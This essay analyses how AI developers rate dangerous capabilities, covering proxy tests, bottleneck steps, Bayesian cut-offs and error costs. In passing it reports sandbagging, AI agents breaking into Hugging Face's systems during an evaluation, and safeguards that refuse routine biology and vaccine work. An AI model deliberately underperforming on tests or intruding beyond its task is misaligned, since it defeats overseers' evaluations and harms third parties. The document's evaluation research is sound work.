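# Conservative proxies versus demonstrated harm in rating dangerous AI capabilities

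## What a capability rating decides and what evidence it can rest on

A dangerous-capability rating is an AI developer's judgement on whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, or could cause it without anyone's help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy the company uses to rate its models, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers mostly look for such abilities in three fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and AI systems that act, or do AI research, on their own.

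Under a frontier AI safety policy, a developer writes down a capability threshold, a description of an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. The developer then tests each new model against the threshold and applies the safeguards if the model has crossed it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies of this sort in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which several of them belong, says in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that fixing the trigger in advance should keep developers from adding safeguards too early or too late.

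Under OpenAI's rule for biology, a model's capability rating decides which safeguards it needs and when. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not release such a model until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. At the higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards in place while the model is still in development. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who gets access, and protection against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at first went further. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research institute GovAI, it committed to pause development if it could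 not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model may have a dangerous capability and still cause no harm where its developer plans to deploy it, so crossing a threshold does not predict disaster. Deciding whether a model has crossed one also takes judgement, because thresholds are described in words and tests produce numbers. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, for instance, concerns AI that can "significantly help" people with an undergraduate science background, and there is no standard unit for significant help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' policies, gave Anthropic 25% on whether its thresholds are quantitative, and argued that risk indicators should map to the tests a developer actually runs. Anthropic partly concedes the point in its *Responsible Scaling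 Policy* (2026), in the version in force from July, where it writes that it cannot yet give highly specific advance detail on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

### Precursors, proxy tests and demonstrations

A precursor is an ability that is one step towards a harm, or that usually appears before the ability to cause it. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) uses a narrower sense, in which a precursor is a "but for" skill, without which the dangerous action is impossible. A model without such a skill cannot cause the harm, but having the skill does not show that it can, because other obstacles may remain. If the precursor is only an ability that tends to appear earlier, such as scoring highly in general science, its absence does not prove that the model is unable to cause the harm, because the model might acquire the dangerous ability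 by another route.

A proxy test is a cheaper or safer test whose result stands in for the dangerous ability itself. People often confuse proxy tests with precursors, which are abilities of the model. For example, the ability to talk a novice through a failed laboratory procedure is a precursor to helping with a biological weapon, while a set of written troubleshooting questions is a proxy test. An evaluator who bases a rating on a score on those questions therefore infers useful laboratory guidance from written answers, and help with a weapon from useful guidance, and either inference can be wrong.

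An end-to-end demonstration removes most of that distance because the model, or a person using it, completes every step of the real task or of a close, safe substitute.

### The ladder of evidence

Several kinds of evidence fall between a quiz score and an actual catastrophe. The first four examples below are based on the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of testing practice. The last two come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the company's preparations to release a model with strong cyber abilities.

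| Kind of evidence | A plain example | What a strong result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | A model answers questions about virology experiments that went wrong, and evaluators compare its score with experts' | Whether anyone could act on the answers |
| Single subtasks | A model solves a "capture the flag" exercise, a security puzzle with a hidden token as the prize | Whether the model can link one step to the next |
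| Simulated chains | A model finds and exploits flaws in a software test environment, from start to finish, with no human guidance | Whether real targets are harder |
| Uplift trials | Novices attempt laboratory tasks, some with a model's help and some with only ordinary online resources | Whether success at safe tasks carries over to dangerous ones |
| End-to-end demonstrations | A model turns unknown flaws in a well-defended browser into working control of the machine beneath it | Whether an attacker could get the same help past the safeguards |
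| Incidents in the world | AI agents break into an outside organisation's systems | How often it would happen again, and under what conditions |

The order is rough, because a simulated chain measures what a model does alone, an uplift trial measures what people do with it, and the better evidence depends on which harm the evaluator is worried about. The time and resources required rise more steadily. Automated benchmarks take days. Closer study of particular obstacles takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings raise questions. Uplift trials take so many resources that the Frontier Model Forum suggests running them periodically to gauge AI systems in general, rather than for each release.

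Proxy tests are useful mainly for clearing weak models. If a new model scores consistently below an older one that its developer already judged safe, the developer can usually stop testing there. This works only while the test can still tell models apart. Once models score near the top, which is called saturation, there are no low scores to clear them with, and a high score adds little information.

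Evidence from higher up the ladder is also uncertain. An uplift trial can overstate the danger because it gives novices a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which real attackers would have to find for themselves. It can also understate the danger, because a real effect may be lost in statistical noise when there are few participants. The task is also nearly always a stand-in for the real one. As a minimum standard, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for measuring such uplift, recommends that researchers check that the proxy predicts results on similar tasks, for example with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, before they extend findings to a dissimilar target task. R² is the share of the variation in one result that another accounts for, so a proxy that only just met this threshold would leave about three quarters of the variation unexplained, even among similar tasks.

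### Three verdicts

An evaluator can reach one of three verdicts. *Ruled out* means the evidence establishes, with enough confidence, that the model is below the threshold. *Shown* means it establishes that the model is at or above the threshold. *Not ruled out* covers everything in between and causes most of the difficulty in rating AI models.

When a developer has shown that a model has a capability, or ruled it out, the policy already sets out what to do. When the capability is only "not ruled out", the developer doesn't know whether the condition in the policy's if-then rule is met. This verdict describes the evidence more than the model. Two models can both receive it even if experts would put the chance of danger at 2% for one and 90% for the other, and a developer can reach it just by testing badly. The developer still has to release the model with the safeguards, release it without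 them, or hold it back.

A false negative, which rates a model below a threshold it has crossed, leaves a dangerous model in use without adequate protection, while a false positive, which rates a model above a threshold it has not crossed, leads to restrictions that protect nobody. Developers increasingly use provisional ratings, treating a model as above the threshold because they cannot rule this out. This accepts more false positives in exchange for fewer false negatives. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a provisional rating in May 2025. In August 2026, some weeks before it concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold, OpenAI tightened its controls on the model for the same reason, as it explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

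When it revised its policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies ended. Faster progress is likely to leave more models in this zone, because models will pass the quick tests sooner and more of them will be superseded before slow tests finish. Anthropic could apply safeguards to its own models as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

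### Three places where caution can enter

When a developer calls its approach "conservative", the word can refer to the measurement, the threshold or the response. These do different work.

Measuring capabilities cautiously requires strong elicitation, which means trying to draw out everything a model can do. OpenAI tests with the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because users will discover better techniques after release. How much effort is enough depends on the adversary. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes an exception for AI research for this reason. Google does not expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into using its models for AI research than it does itself, so it can also learn from its own experience of using them.

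A cautious threshold prompts action at a score below the one that would cause real concern. Developers usually do this with an alert threshold, a test score set in advance that triggers closer study or early safeguards. Google DeepMind (2024), Google's AI laboratory, announced "early warning evaluations" that it would run often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. In the current version of the policy, Google sets alert thresholds to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment, and it can move them if progress shrinks the safety buffer. An alert starts an inquiry rather than establishing that the model is dangerous, and the inquiry may end with Google raising the alert threshold because the model is still far from the critical level.

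A developer responds cautiously when it applies safeguards before finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI commits to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross one, even without a formal determination. A provisional rating goes further by putting the safeguards into force.

Suppose experts think that a score of 80 on some test corresponds to the threshold, and the developer has set an alert level of 65. A model scores 58 with ordinary prompting and 70 with better tools and more computing time. The stronger measurement raises the developer's estimate of the model's capability, and because the new score is above the alert level, the developer has reason to investigate further. Whether to restrict the model during the investigation is a separate decision that the score and the alert level don't determine.

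Mixing these up can make a developer too cautious or not cautious enough. A developer that sets a low alert level to make up for weak elicitation, and later improves the elicitation, counts the same worry twice unless it also raises the level. Another may advertise its rigorous testing but refuse to act until someone completes the whole attack. Keeping precaution in the response where possible is also more honest. Saying "We have not shown this, and we are applying the safeguards anyway" leaves the evidence as it was for others to check, whereas rounding it up to "shown" misstates it.

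### Why the full test may not be available

Evaluators often cannot test for the worst harms directly. No ethics board would let novices make a pathogen to find out whether a chatbot helps, which is why *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends stand-in tasks despite their weaknesses. The law is another barrier, because much of the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified. OpenAI concludes that people without access to classified information cannot study the risk fully.

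A realistic test can also do damage, and the more realistic the test environment is, the more its safety depends on how well it is contained. OpenAI reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, were running a cybersecurity evaluation at the time.

Other harms can be proven only once they have begun. OpenAI gives two indicators that a model can improve AI by itself. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does research better than any human. The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anyone who waits for the lagging indicator will have proof only after months of the acceleration that the threshold is meant to catch. Anthropic avoids this wait because its threshold for AI research is met when it observes *or expects* a doubling in the rate of progress,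 though an expectation is again a judgement from precursors.

### The case for counting precursors and the case for requiring proof

Those who would count the precursor argue first that the harm may be irreversible. The Frontier Model Forum observes that the risks these policies cover may strike suddenly, without adequate warning, and leave no time to react. Safeguards also take time to build, so a developer that waits for the demonstration before starting on them starts late. Pistillo adds that precursors can serve as "penultimate redlines", which a model crosses before it reaches the critical one. He also argues that outsiders could check whether a model has a small, well-defined skill more easily than whether it provides "meaningfully improved assistance".

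Those who would require a demonstration reply that precursors are misleading. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that benchmarks test isolated tasks and leave out outside obstacles, such as restricted materials and specialised facilities. Experts can also pick the wrong bottleneck. Pistillo grants that they may never agree on which skills lead to catastrophe, and that formal standards are slow, with an international one usually taking about three years. Safeguards also burden people who mean no harm. OpenAI warned that the checks on Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. The same problem arises in biology, where knowledge that helps a weapon-maker also helps someone developing a drug.

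The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers may err towards including too many models for further assessment, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an extra test. This common argument for caution is a good reason to test more, but it doesn't show that missing the ability is worse than restricting a useful model for months. That comparison has to be made separately for each harm.

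Requiring a demonstration makes sense only if someone can carry one out safely and before the harm occurs. Otherwise, the requirement amounts to a decision never to act. Counting a precursor skill as evidence of danger is useful only if some models lack that skill. If every new model has it, the rule rates them all as dangerous and doesn't help identify which ones are.

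## Splitting a harm into steps and choosing the precursor to count

Most abilities that come before a harm make poor warning signs, because harmless models have them too. To find a better sign, an evaluator can split the harm into the steps an attacker must complete and look for the step that stops most attempts today. A model that makes that step much easier raises the likelihood of harm far more than one that only speeds up the easy steps.

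### From a harm to a test

The evaluator starts by naming the actor and the harm, because a step that defeats one attacker may be routine for another. For example, a state weapons programme employs people who can grow a virus, while a novice has to learn how. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) considers cybercriminals who attack large corporations. Its six-step scenario begins with the criminals and their attempts and ends with the economic damage. For each step in between, experts estimate the chance that an attacker who has completed the earlier steps will complete that one.

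Listing the steps is easiest in fields that already have a standard list. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) starts from a seven-stage description of a cyberattack, from scouting the target to acting on the attacker's final objective. The Google DeepMind team used more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to choose seven typical kinds of attack. To find the bottlenecks, it then combined records of past breaches with experts' estimates of how much time, effort and knowledge an attacker needs for each stage.

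A large laboratory trial showed that experts can get the bottleneck wrong. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Half the participants could use the leading AI models of mid-2025 and the internet, and half could use only the internet. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA into plasmids (small circular molecules) and producing a virus.

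| Task | Planned success without AI | Actual success without AI | Actual success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (plasmids) | 58.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The designers planned for cloning to be the easiest task for people without AI, but it was one of the two hardest. The 12% figure for virus production should be read carefully, because participants could attempt that task only after succeeding at cell culture. About one in five of those who got that far without AI produced virus, so the two later tasks were about equally hard. A pilot study with novices would be a better guide to the bottleneck than expert opinion alone.

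Finally, the evaluator chooses a test that tracks the bottleneck. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *FUSE* that existing benchmarks each cover one part of the path to misuse, so a high score may reflect a step that was never the bottleneck. Rodriguez and colleagues build their tests around the bottleneck, measuring how long the model takes compared with a human, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs and whether it can repeat its success against many targets.

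### What a pass or a failure can establish

A step is necessary if nobody can cause the harm without completing it, as with Pistillo's "but for" skills. A model's failure on a test of such a step can rule out the capability, but passing does not show that the model has it.

An ability is sufficient for a harm if anyone who has it can cause that harm. A model that finds an unknown flaw in a well-defended browser and uses it to take over the computer has shown that it can break into computers. A model that fails to do this might still get in with a stolen password, so failing doesn't show that it is unable to break into computers.

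For many popular proxy tests, passing is neither necessary nor sufficient for causing the harm. A person can fail a written virology exam and still follow a protocol, or pass the exam and ruin every cell culture. Scores on such tests can change an evaluator's estimate of the danger, but they cannot prove that the danger is present or absent.

A failed end-to-end test is especially easy to misread. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of AI agents on long security tasks, checked how far each run had got. In most of the failed runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, the model never obtained the information it was supposed to reuse later in the task. It had at first seemed poor at reusing information, but those runs gave almost no evidence of whether it could. An evaluator can avoid this problem by starting the model at the step being tested.

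A few failures at a step also don't show that a model can't do it. After ten failures in a row, its success rate could still be as high as 31%, at 97.5% confidence. Failures at several necessary steps rule out more, since an attacker must pass them all, but how much more depends on what an attacker loses by failing. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works this out for a 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation in which models failed all ten tries at each of four steps. It calculates how many tries in total, across all steps, an attacker could make before the chance of completing all four might exceed 1%.

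The record covers at least 169 attempts (185 by a more exact calculation) if the attacker must start over after every failure, but only 10 if the attacker keeps all progress. An intruder who keeps a foothold in a network after a failed move is closer to the second case, so the same run of failures supports a much weaker claim about hacking than about a task that must be completed in one go. These figures assume that the attacker has no other route and that the model does no better in real use than in the prepared test states.

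### Multiplying the steps

Take a harm with five necessary steps whose outcomes are independent, so that success at one step does not change the odds at another. An attacker has an 80% chance at each of four steps and a 10% chance at the bottleneck. The chance of completing all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 4%.

If a model raises the success rate of the bottleneck step to 50%, the attacker's overall chance of success becomes 0.8⁴ × 0.5, or about 20%, which is five times what it was without the model. An evaluator who treated the bottleneck as the whole harm would report 50%, about 2.4 times too high.

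The chance of passing the bottleneck rose fivefold, and so did the total chance. The two would rise by the same ratio whatever the chances at the other steps, provided the model didn't change them. The bottleneck is therefore a good measure of how much a model changes the risk, but not of how large the risk is. A model that instead made one of the easy steps certain would raise the total only from 4.1% to 5.1%.

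Real steps are seldom independent. Suppose the tenth of attackers who can already pass the bottleneck are skilled enough to pass every other step too. If the average chance at each easy step is still 80%, the other attackers must have about a 78% chance at each. Without the model, 10% of attackers complete every step. With it, another 40% get past the bottleneck, but they are less skilled and often fail later. The share who complete every step rises to about 25%, which is higher than in the independent case but only two and a half times the share without the model.

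| Assumption | Total without the model | Total with the model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 4.1% | 20.5% | 5.0 times |
| A skilled tenth of attackers pass every step | 10% | 24.6% | 2.5 times |
| The model also lifts each easy step to 90% | 4.1% | 32.8% | 8.0 times |
| A second, independent route works 10% of the time | 13.7% | 28.4% | 2.1 times |

If everyone who passes the bottleneck also passes every other step, the total success rate with the model would be 50%, and counting the bottleneck alone would give exactly the right figure. So 50% is the maximum for this route. How far the actual rate falls below that depends on how strongly success at one step correlates with success at the others.

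The laboratory trial shows roughly how large the effect is. Multiplying the three success rates for people without AI predicts that 1.2% would finish the whole sequence, but 6.6% did. With AI, the prediction is 2.0% and the result was 5.2%. Part of the gap exists because the rate for virus production already includes success at cell culture. Leaving out cell culture raises the predictions to 2.2% and 2.8%, still well below the actual rates. The rest of the gap probably reflects differences between people. A careful person tends to do well at several tasks, and the 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions mostly failed at everything. Only nine people in the trial finished the sequence, so the exact gap is uncertain, though its direction is as expected.

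Hong and colleagues allowed for some correlation between steps when they planned the trial. Their expected rates without AI multiply to 13%, but they forecast 18.8% because they assumed a moderate correlation between cell culture and virus production. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) multiplies probabilities where an attack needs every technique, but first makes each probability depend on the AI's benchmark scores. This captures some of the correlation, because a more capable model is likely to be better at several steps.

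Alternative routes are a bigger problem for the method, because a step that an attacker can bypass isn't necessary. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) compared the multiplied success rates with how often AI agents solved ten multi-step tasks. When a run counted only if the agent completed every step in the prescribed order, the estimates were good, with one task outside the margin of error. When any correct final answer counted, the method underestimated the agents on seven of the ten tasks, because they had found routes that the list of steps left out. This happened even though the researchers had picked highly sequential tasks, which should have favoured the method. An attacker who cares only about the result can also use routes that aren't on the list.

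### When one missing step decides the verdict

A critique from June 2026 argues that thresholds defined by an end state, such as being able to develop a novel biological weapon, bias evaluators towards finding that a model has not crossed them. An evaluator needs evidence about the whole chain of steps to conclude that a model has crossed such a threshold, but only one missing or uncertain step to conclude that it has not. The test that would supply evidence about the whole chain would be unethical, so someone can always call proxy evidence suggestive but insufficient, even in good faith. A developer may still add safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5 after placing it below the threshold for novel weapons, but no prior commitment requires it to.

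The critique proposes keeping these thresholds as red lines and adding intermediate warning levels below them, each tied to a bottleneck. Developers would base the levels on measurements such as how long novices take to finish a task with a model's help or how often a human has to correct the model. They would fix the margins before seeing the results. Partial evidence would count in favour of escalating, and a developer that chose not to escalate would have to explain why.

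The diagnosis is only partly right, because pointing to one missing step is good reasoning if the step is necessary and really is missing. The mistake is to treat an uncertain step as missing, when the proper verdict is "not ruled out". An evaluator can avoid much of the bias by holding the claim that a step is missing to the same standard as any other evidence. For example, the evaluator can check whether the model failed after a serious effort to make it succeed, and whether the attacker could buy the missing item, hire someone or take another route. Even then, a bias remains if the policy attaches no consequence to "not ruled out", and warning levels would supply one.

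This approach risks making every precursor a trigger for escalation. If a developer split a harm into 20 steps and set a warning level for each, with independent errors and a 5% chance of a false alarm at each level, 64% of harmless models would set off at least one false alarm. Capable models also improve at nearly everything, so every new release would soon reach at least one warning level.

The laboratory trial shows how this could happen. Participants with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and at 21 of the 22 stages tracked across the tasks, a larger share of them succeeded. A warning level based on time to completion, as the proposal suggests, could easily have tripped. Yet participants with AI were no more likely to finish the whole sequence. Cell culture was not the bottleneck, since more than half the participants managed it without AI. A warning level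 on cloning would not have tripped, because people with AI did slightly worse at it. Whether a warning level on virus production tripped would have depended on the margin it required, since 18% succeeded with AI and 12% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

This suggests putting warning levels only on steps where most attempts fail without AI. The level should also measure improvement over what attackers can already get from search engines and older models, so that a skill every model has had for years does not trigger it. A developer could estimate how much success at the bottleneck step would have to improve to double the chance of the whole harm, and set the threshold at that improvement. The developer would also need a rule for withdrawing a level, for instance when a large enough trial of the full chain finds no meaningful effect. The trial by Hong and colleagues would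 not have met that standard, because its result is compatible with anything from a fourfold fall in completion to a 2.6-fold rise.

The bottleneck also changes once a model has made the hardest step easy. Another step then stops most attempts, and the developer learns nothing more from a warning level on the old one. The developer would have to repeat the analysis as models improve, so the scheme takes more work than a fixed list of thresholds.

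### Checking that a proxy predicts the real task

All of this depends on the proxy test, which may not predict the step it stands for. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17% when they answered questions and wrote code at a computer. But novices doing physical laboratory work in the trial by Hong and colleagues got no clear benefit overall. The two studies used different people and tasks, so they don't measure how well one result predicts the other, but anyone who had inferred laboratory success from the computer tasks would have expected far too much. AI users did better on every computer-based test except a long-form virology exercise. Shorter questions may be easier to get right with AI because they don't require coordinating the steps of a long procedure.

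Since researchers cannot run the real task for the worst harms, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes checking a proxy against similar safe tasks, and offers a way to measure how similar two tasks are. In its example, experts give each task 18 scores, covering the thinking it demands, the fields of knowledge it draws on, the resources it needs, and features of the risk, such as how easily others could detect the activity. A formula combines the scores for two tasks into a similarity index, with more weight on the features that matter most in that field. Researchers would then run uplift trials on many pairs of tasks to see whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on the other, and how this relationship changes with similarity.

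The paper gives two different standards for a good enough prediction. Its main text uses an R² of 0.25, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between predicted and actual results. The minimum correlation recommended in its appendix is only 0.25, an R² of about 0.06, so a proxy could meet that standard and leave about 94% of the variation unexplained. A correlation that low may be enough for deciding which models to study further, but it is far too weak to conclude that a model is safe.

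The index is untested. The paper's worked example compares designing a protocol to make a harmless protein with planning how to acquire dual-use biological materials. The two tasks get a similarity of 0.78, which the paper converts into an 88% chance that the proxy would meet the appendix's standard. But the conversion uses values assumed for illustration, and with those values even a similarity of zero would give a 68% chance. The formula also has no fixed scale, since doubling all the weights halves the index. The two tasks differ most on several of the risk features, which make one of them dangerous. The paper presents the scheme as a starting point and says experts and experiments should settle the details. Until they do, an evaluator can use the 18 features as a checklist of ways a proxy might differ from the real task, but should disregard the index.

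*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also proposes fitting a regression to earlier uplift trials and using it to forecast, from benchmark scores, how much a new model would help people. Developers would save new trials for spot checks and for models with worrying forecasts. This would ease the problem of trials finishing after newer models have appeared. However, researchers have run few such trials, and each new leading model tends to score beyond the range of older ones, where a regression is least reliable.

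### Signs of a bad proxy

A proxy that once predicted well can stop doing so. Saturation is the easiest fault to spot, because the best models' scores bunch near the maximum. This happened on one of the tasks in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, and the researchers could no longer use its final scores for the comparison they had planned.

A model may also have seen the answers during training and so pass a test without having the ability, which undermines any claim to have shown a capability. The risk grows as a test ages and people discuss it online. Rodriguez and colleagues guarded against it by using 50 unpublished challenges from an outside company. Evaluators can also write new versions of old questions and see whether the score drops.

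Weak elicitation has the opposite effect. The evaluator does not draw out an ability the model has, so the model's failure cannot rule that ability out. Failed runs often show the cause. A model that stops because a tool crashed or because it misread the required format would probably succeed after small repairs, so an evaluator should not count that failure as inability. A model that repeatedly pursues a wrong idea, despite good tools and plenty of time, gives better evidence of inability. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, is harder to judge because the failed runs may look like honest mistakes.

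Trials with human participants can suffer from weak elicitation too. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, though much of the work involved judging by eye whether cells were healthy. More practised users might have got more help from the same models. But the participants who used AI most did not clearly do better at cell culture, so more practice might not have changed the result.

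## Setting the level of proof from the cost of each error

Even a good proxy test is sometimes wrong, so someone has to decide how likely it must be that a model has crossed a threshold before safeguards are worth imposing. Decision theory has a formula for setting that probability based on how bad each kind of error would be.

### The cut-off

Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the capability threshold, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Both costs are measured against what the right decision would have cost. A developer that applies safeguards makes an error only if the model is below the threshold, so its expected cost of error is (1 − p) × C_FP. A developer that does not apply them has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Safeguards are the cheaper choice when

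p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 50% if they are equal and 10% if a false negative costs nine times as much as a false positive. The formula is not inherently cautious, since the cut-off rises above 50% when a false positive costs more. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses the formula to decide whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal allocation sequence. In its main results, a false negative (wrongly taking a kidney out of the sequence) costs half as much as a false positive, so the cut-off is two thirds.

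A more practical version of the formula applies to safeguards. Suppose they cost K whether or not the model is dangerous, and prevent harm worth B if it is. A false positive then costs K, and a false negative costs B − K, which is the harm minus the money saved on safeguards. The formula then gives a cut-off of K / B. If safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent $400 million of expected harm from a dangerous model (both figures are invented), they are worth applying once p, the probability that the model is dangerous, exceeds 12.5%.

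B is the harm the safeguards would prevent, which is less than the harm the model could do. It already accounts for the chance that nobody tries to misuse the model, that an attempt fails, or that an attacker gets past the safeguards.

### What a test result does to the probability

Suppose evaluators think a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before they test it. Their proxy test catches 95% of dangerous models and clears 60% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. The test would flag 95 of the dangerous models and 360 of the safe ones, so a flagged model has a 95 in 455 chance of being dangerous, or about 21%. It would clear 5 dangerous models and 540 safe ones, so a cleared model has a 5 in 545 chance of being dangerous, or about 0.9%.

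This is Bayes' rule, which is easier to use with odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how often dangerous models produce a result, divided by how often safe models do. A positive result has a ratio of 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4, and a negative result has a ratio of 0.05 / 0.60, or one twelfth. The negative result is much stronger evidence because this test rarely misses a dangerous model but often flags a safe one.

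What the developer should do with the result depends on the costs.

| Cost of a false negative, relative to a false positive | Cut-off | With no test (10%) | After a positive result (21%) | After a negative result (0.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25% | No safeguards | No safeguards | No safeguards |
| 5 times | 17% | No safeguards | Safeguards | No safeguards |
| 50 times | 2% | Safeguards | Safeguards | No safeguards |
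| 200 times | 0.5% | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |

This test can change the decision only if a false negative is between about 3.8 and 108 times as bad as a false positive, and a developer can work out that range before running the test. If a false negative is 5 times as bad, the developer would normally release the model without safeguards, but would add them after a positive result. At 50 times, it would normally apply safeguards unless the result was negative. At 3 times or 200 times, the result makes no difference.

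Outside the range, the developer needs stronger evidence, if it is worth obtaining. Kaur (2026) calculates how strong it must be in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. To clear a model, the likelihood ratio of a negative result must be no higher than 1 / (cost ratio × prior odds). With a cost ratio of 200 and prior odds of 1 to 9, that limit is 0.045, and the test in the example has a ratio of 0.083, which is too high. For a negative result to be enough, the test would have to catch more than 97% of dangerous models while still clearing 60% of safe ones.

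In red-teaming, Kaur's own subject, testers try to provoke harmful responses and often get none. Suppose an unacceptable model responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one to one in 2,000. A clean record on 520 prompts, the size of a well-known benchmark, then has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which would lower the 10% in the example only to 7.9%. The same record is strong evidence about more common failures. If the unacceptable model fails once in 100 prompts and the acceptable one half as often, a developer with even prior odds and a cost ratio of 100 needs 915 clean prompts. If the unacceptable model fails once in 10,000 prompts and the acceptable one still half as often, the developer needs more than 92,000.

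### What a false positive costs

The harm from wrongly rating a model as dangerous depends on the safeguards that follow. When Anthropic (2025) released Claude Opus 4, it aimed the safeguards at a narrow set of tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent those questions to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

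Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. In August it retrained the classifier, the smaller AI system that decides which requests to block, and biology-related blocks fell by about 85% in its tests. Most of the original blocks were therefore of questions that Anthropic was willing to let the model answer, such as what a lab result means. The 85% is the drop in blocks, not a false-positive rate, which would be the share of harmless biology questions that were blocked. Anthropic still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

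These mistakes were in classifying requests. Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a weapon, so the model's rating was not a false positive. If the model had been safe, even the correctly blocked requests would have been blocked unnecessarily. Classifier error rates therefore understate the harm done by a mistaken rating.

In May 2026 a benchmark gave 19 leading models the same 141 biology prompts, ranging from benign to dual-use, and the models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of them. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports significant refusal rates on routine tasks across 16 combinations of a model and the software it runs in. The same systems missed many threats that testers concealed, partly because refusals followed the surface wording of a request. Safeguards like these are a poor trade-off because they raise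 K and lower B, and both changes raise the cut-off.

A refusal rate doesn't measure the harm caused by refusing legitimate work. *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research* is a first-hand account by a researcher who answered the Nigerian government's call for vaccines against Lassa fever. The researcher asked three AI systems for guidance on a validated method of vaccine design, and found that safeguards against biological harm also restricted work meant to prevent disease. One account can't establish how common this is, but it shows that the harm from a false positive can include illness as well as inconvenience. In computer security, safeguards also slow down defenders, as OpenAI warned before it released Astra.

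Holding a model back is a more disruptive precaution than the broad block. Anthropic estimated that waiting for better biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

False alarms also reduce trust. In the worked example, 360 of the 455 positive results come from safe models. A developer that announced each positive result as a dangerous capability would be wrong about four times in five, and governments and other companies would have good reason to stop listening. Reporting "about a 21% chance" that the model is dangerous avoids this problem, because the estimate is accurate even if the model turns out to be safe.

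### What a false negative costs

The harm from a missed model is harder to estimate. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the number of attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm each success does, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. For cybercrime, they start from an estimated current global cost of about $500 billion a year (90% confidence interval $100 billion to $1 trillion). A model that added 1% would cause about $5 billion of extra harm a year. Based on the $16.6 billion of losses reported to the FBI in 2024, which they treat as a lower bound, the same 1% would be $166 million, so the choice of baseline alone changes C_FN by a factor of 30.

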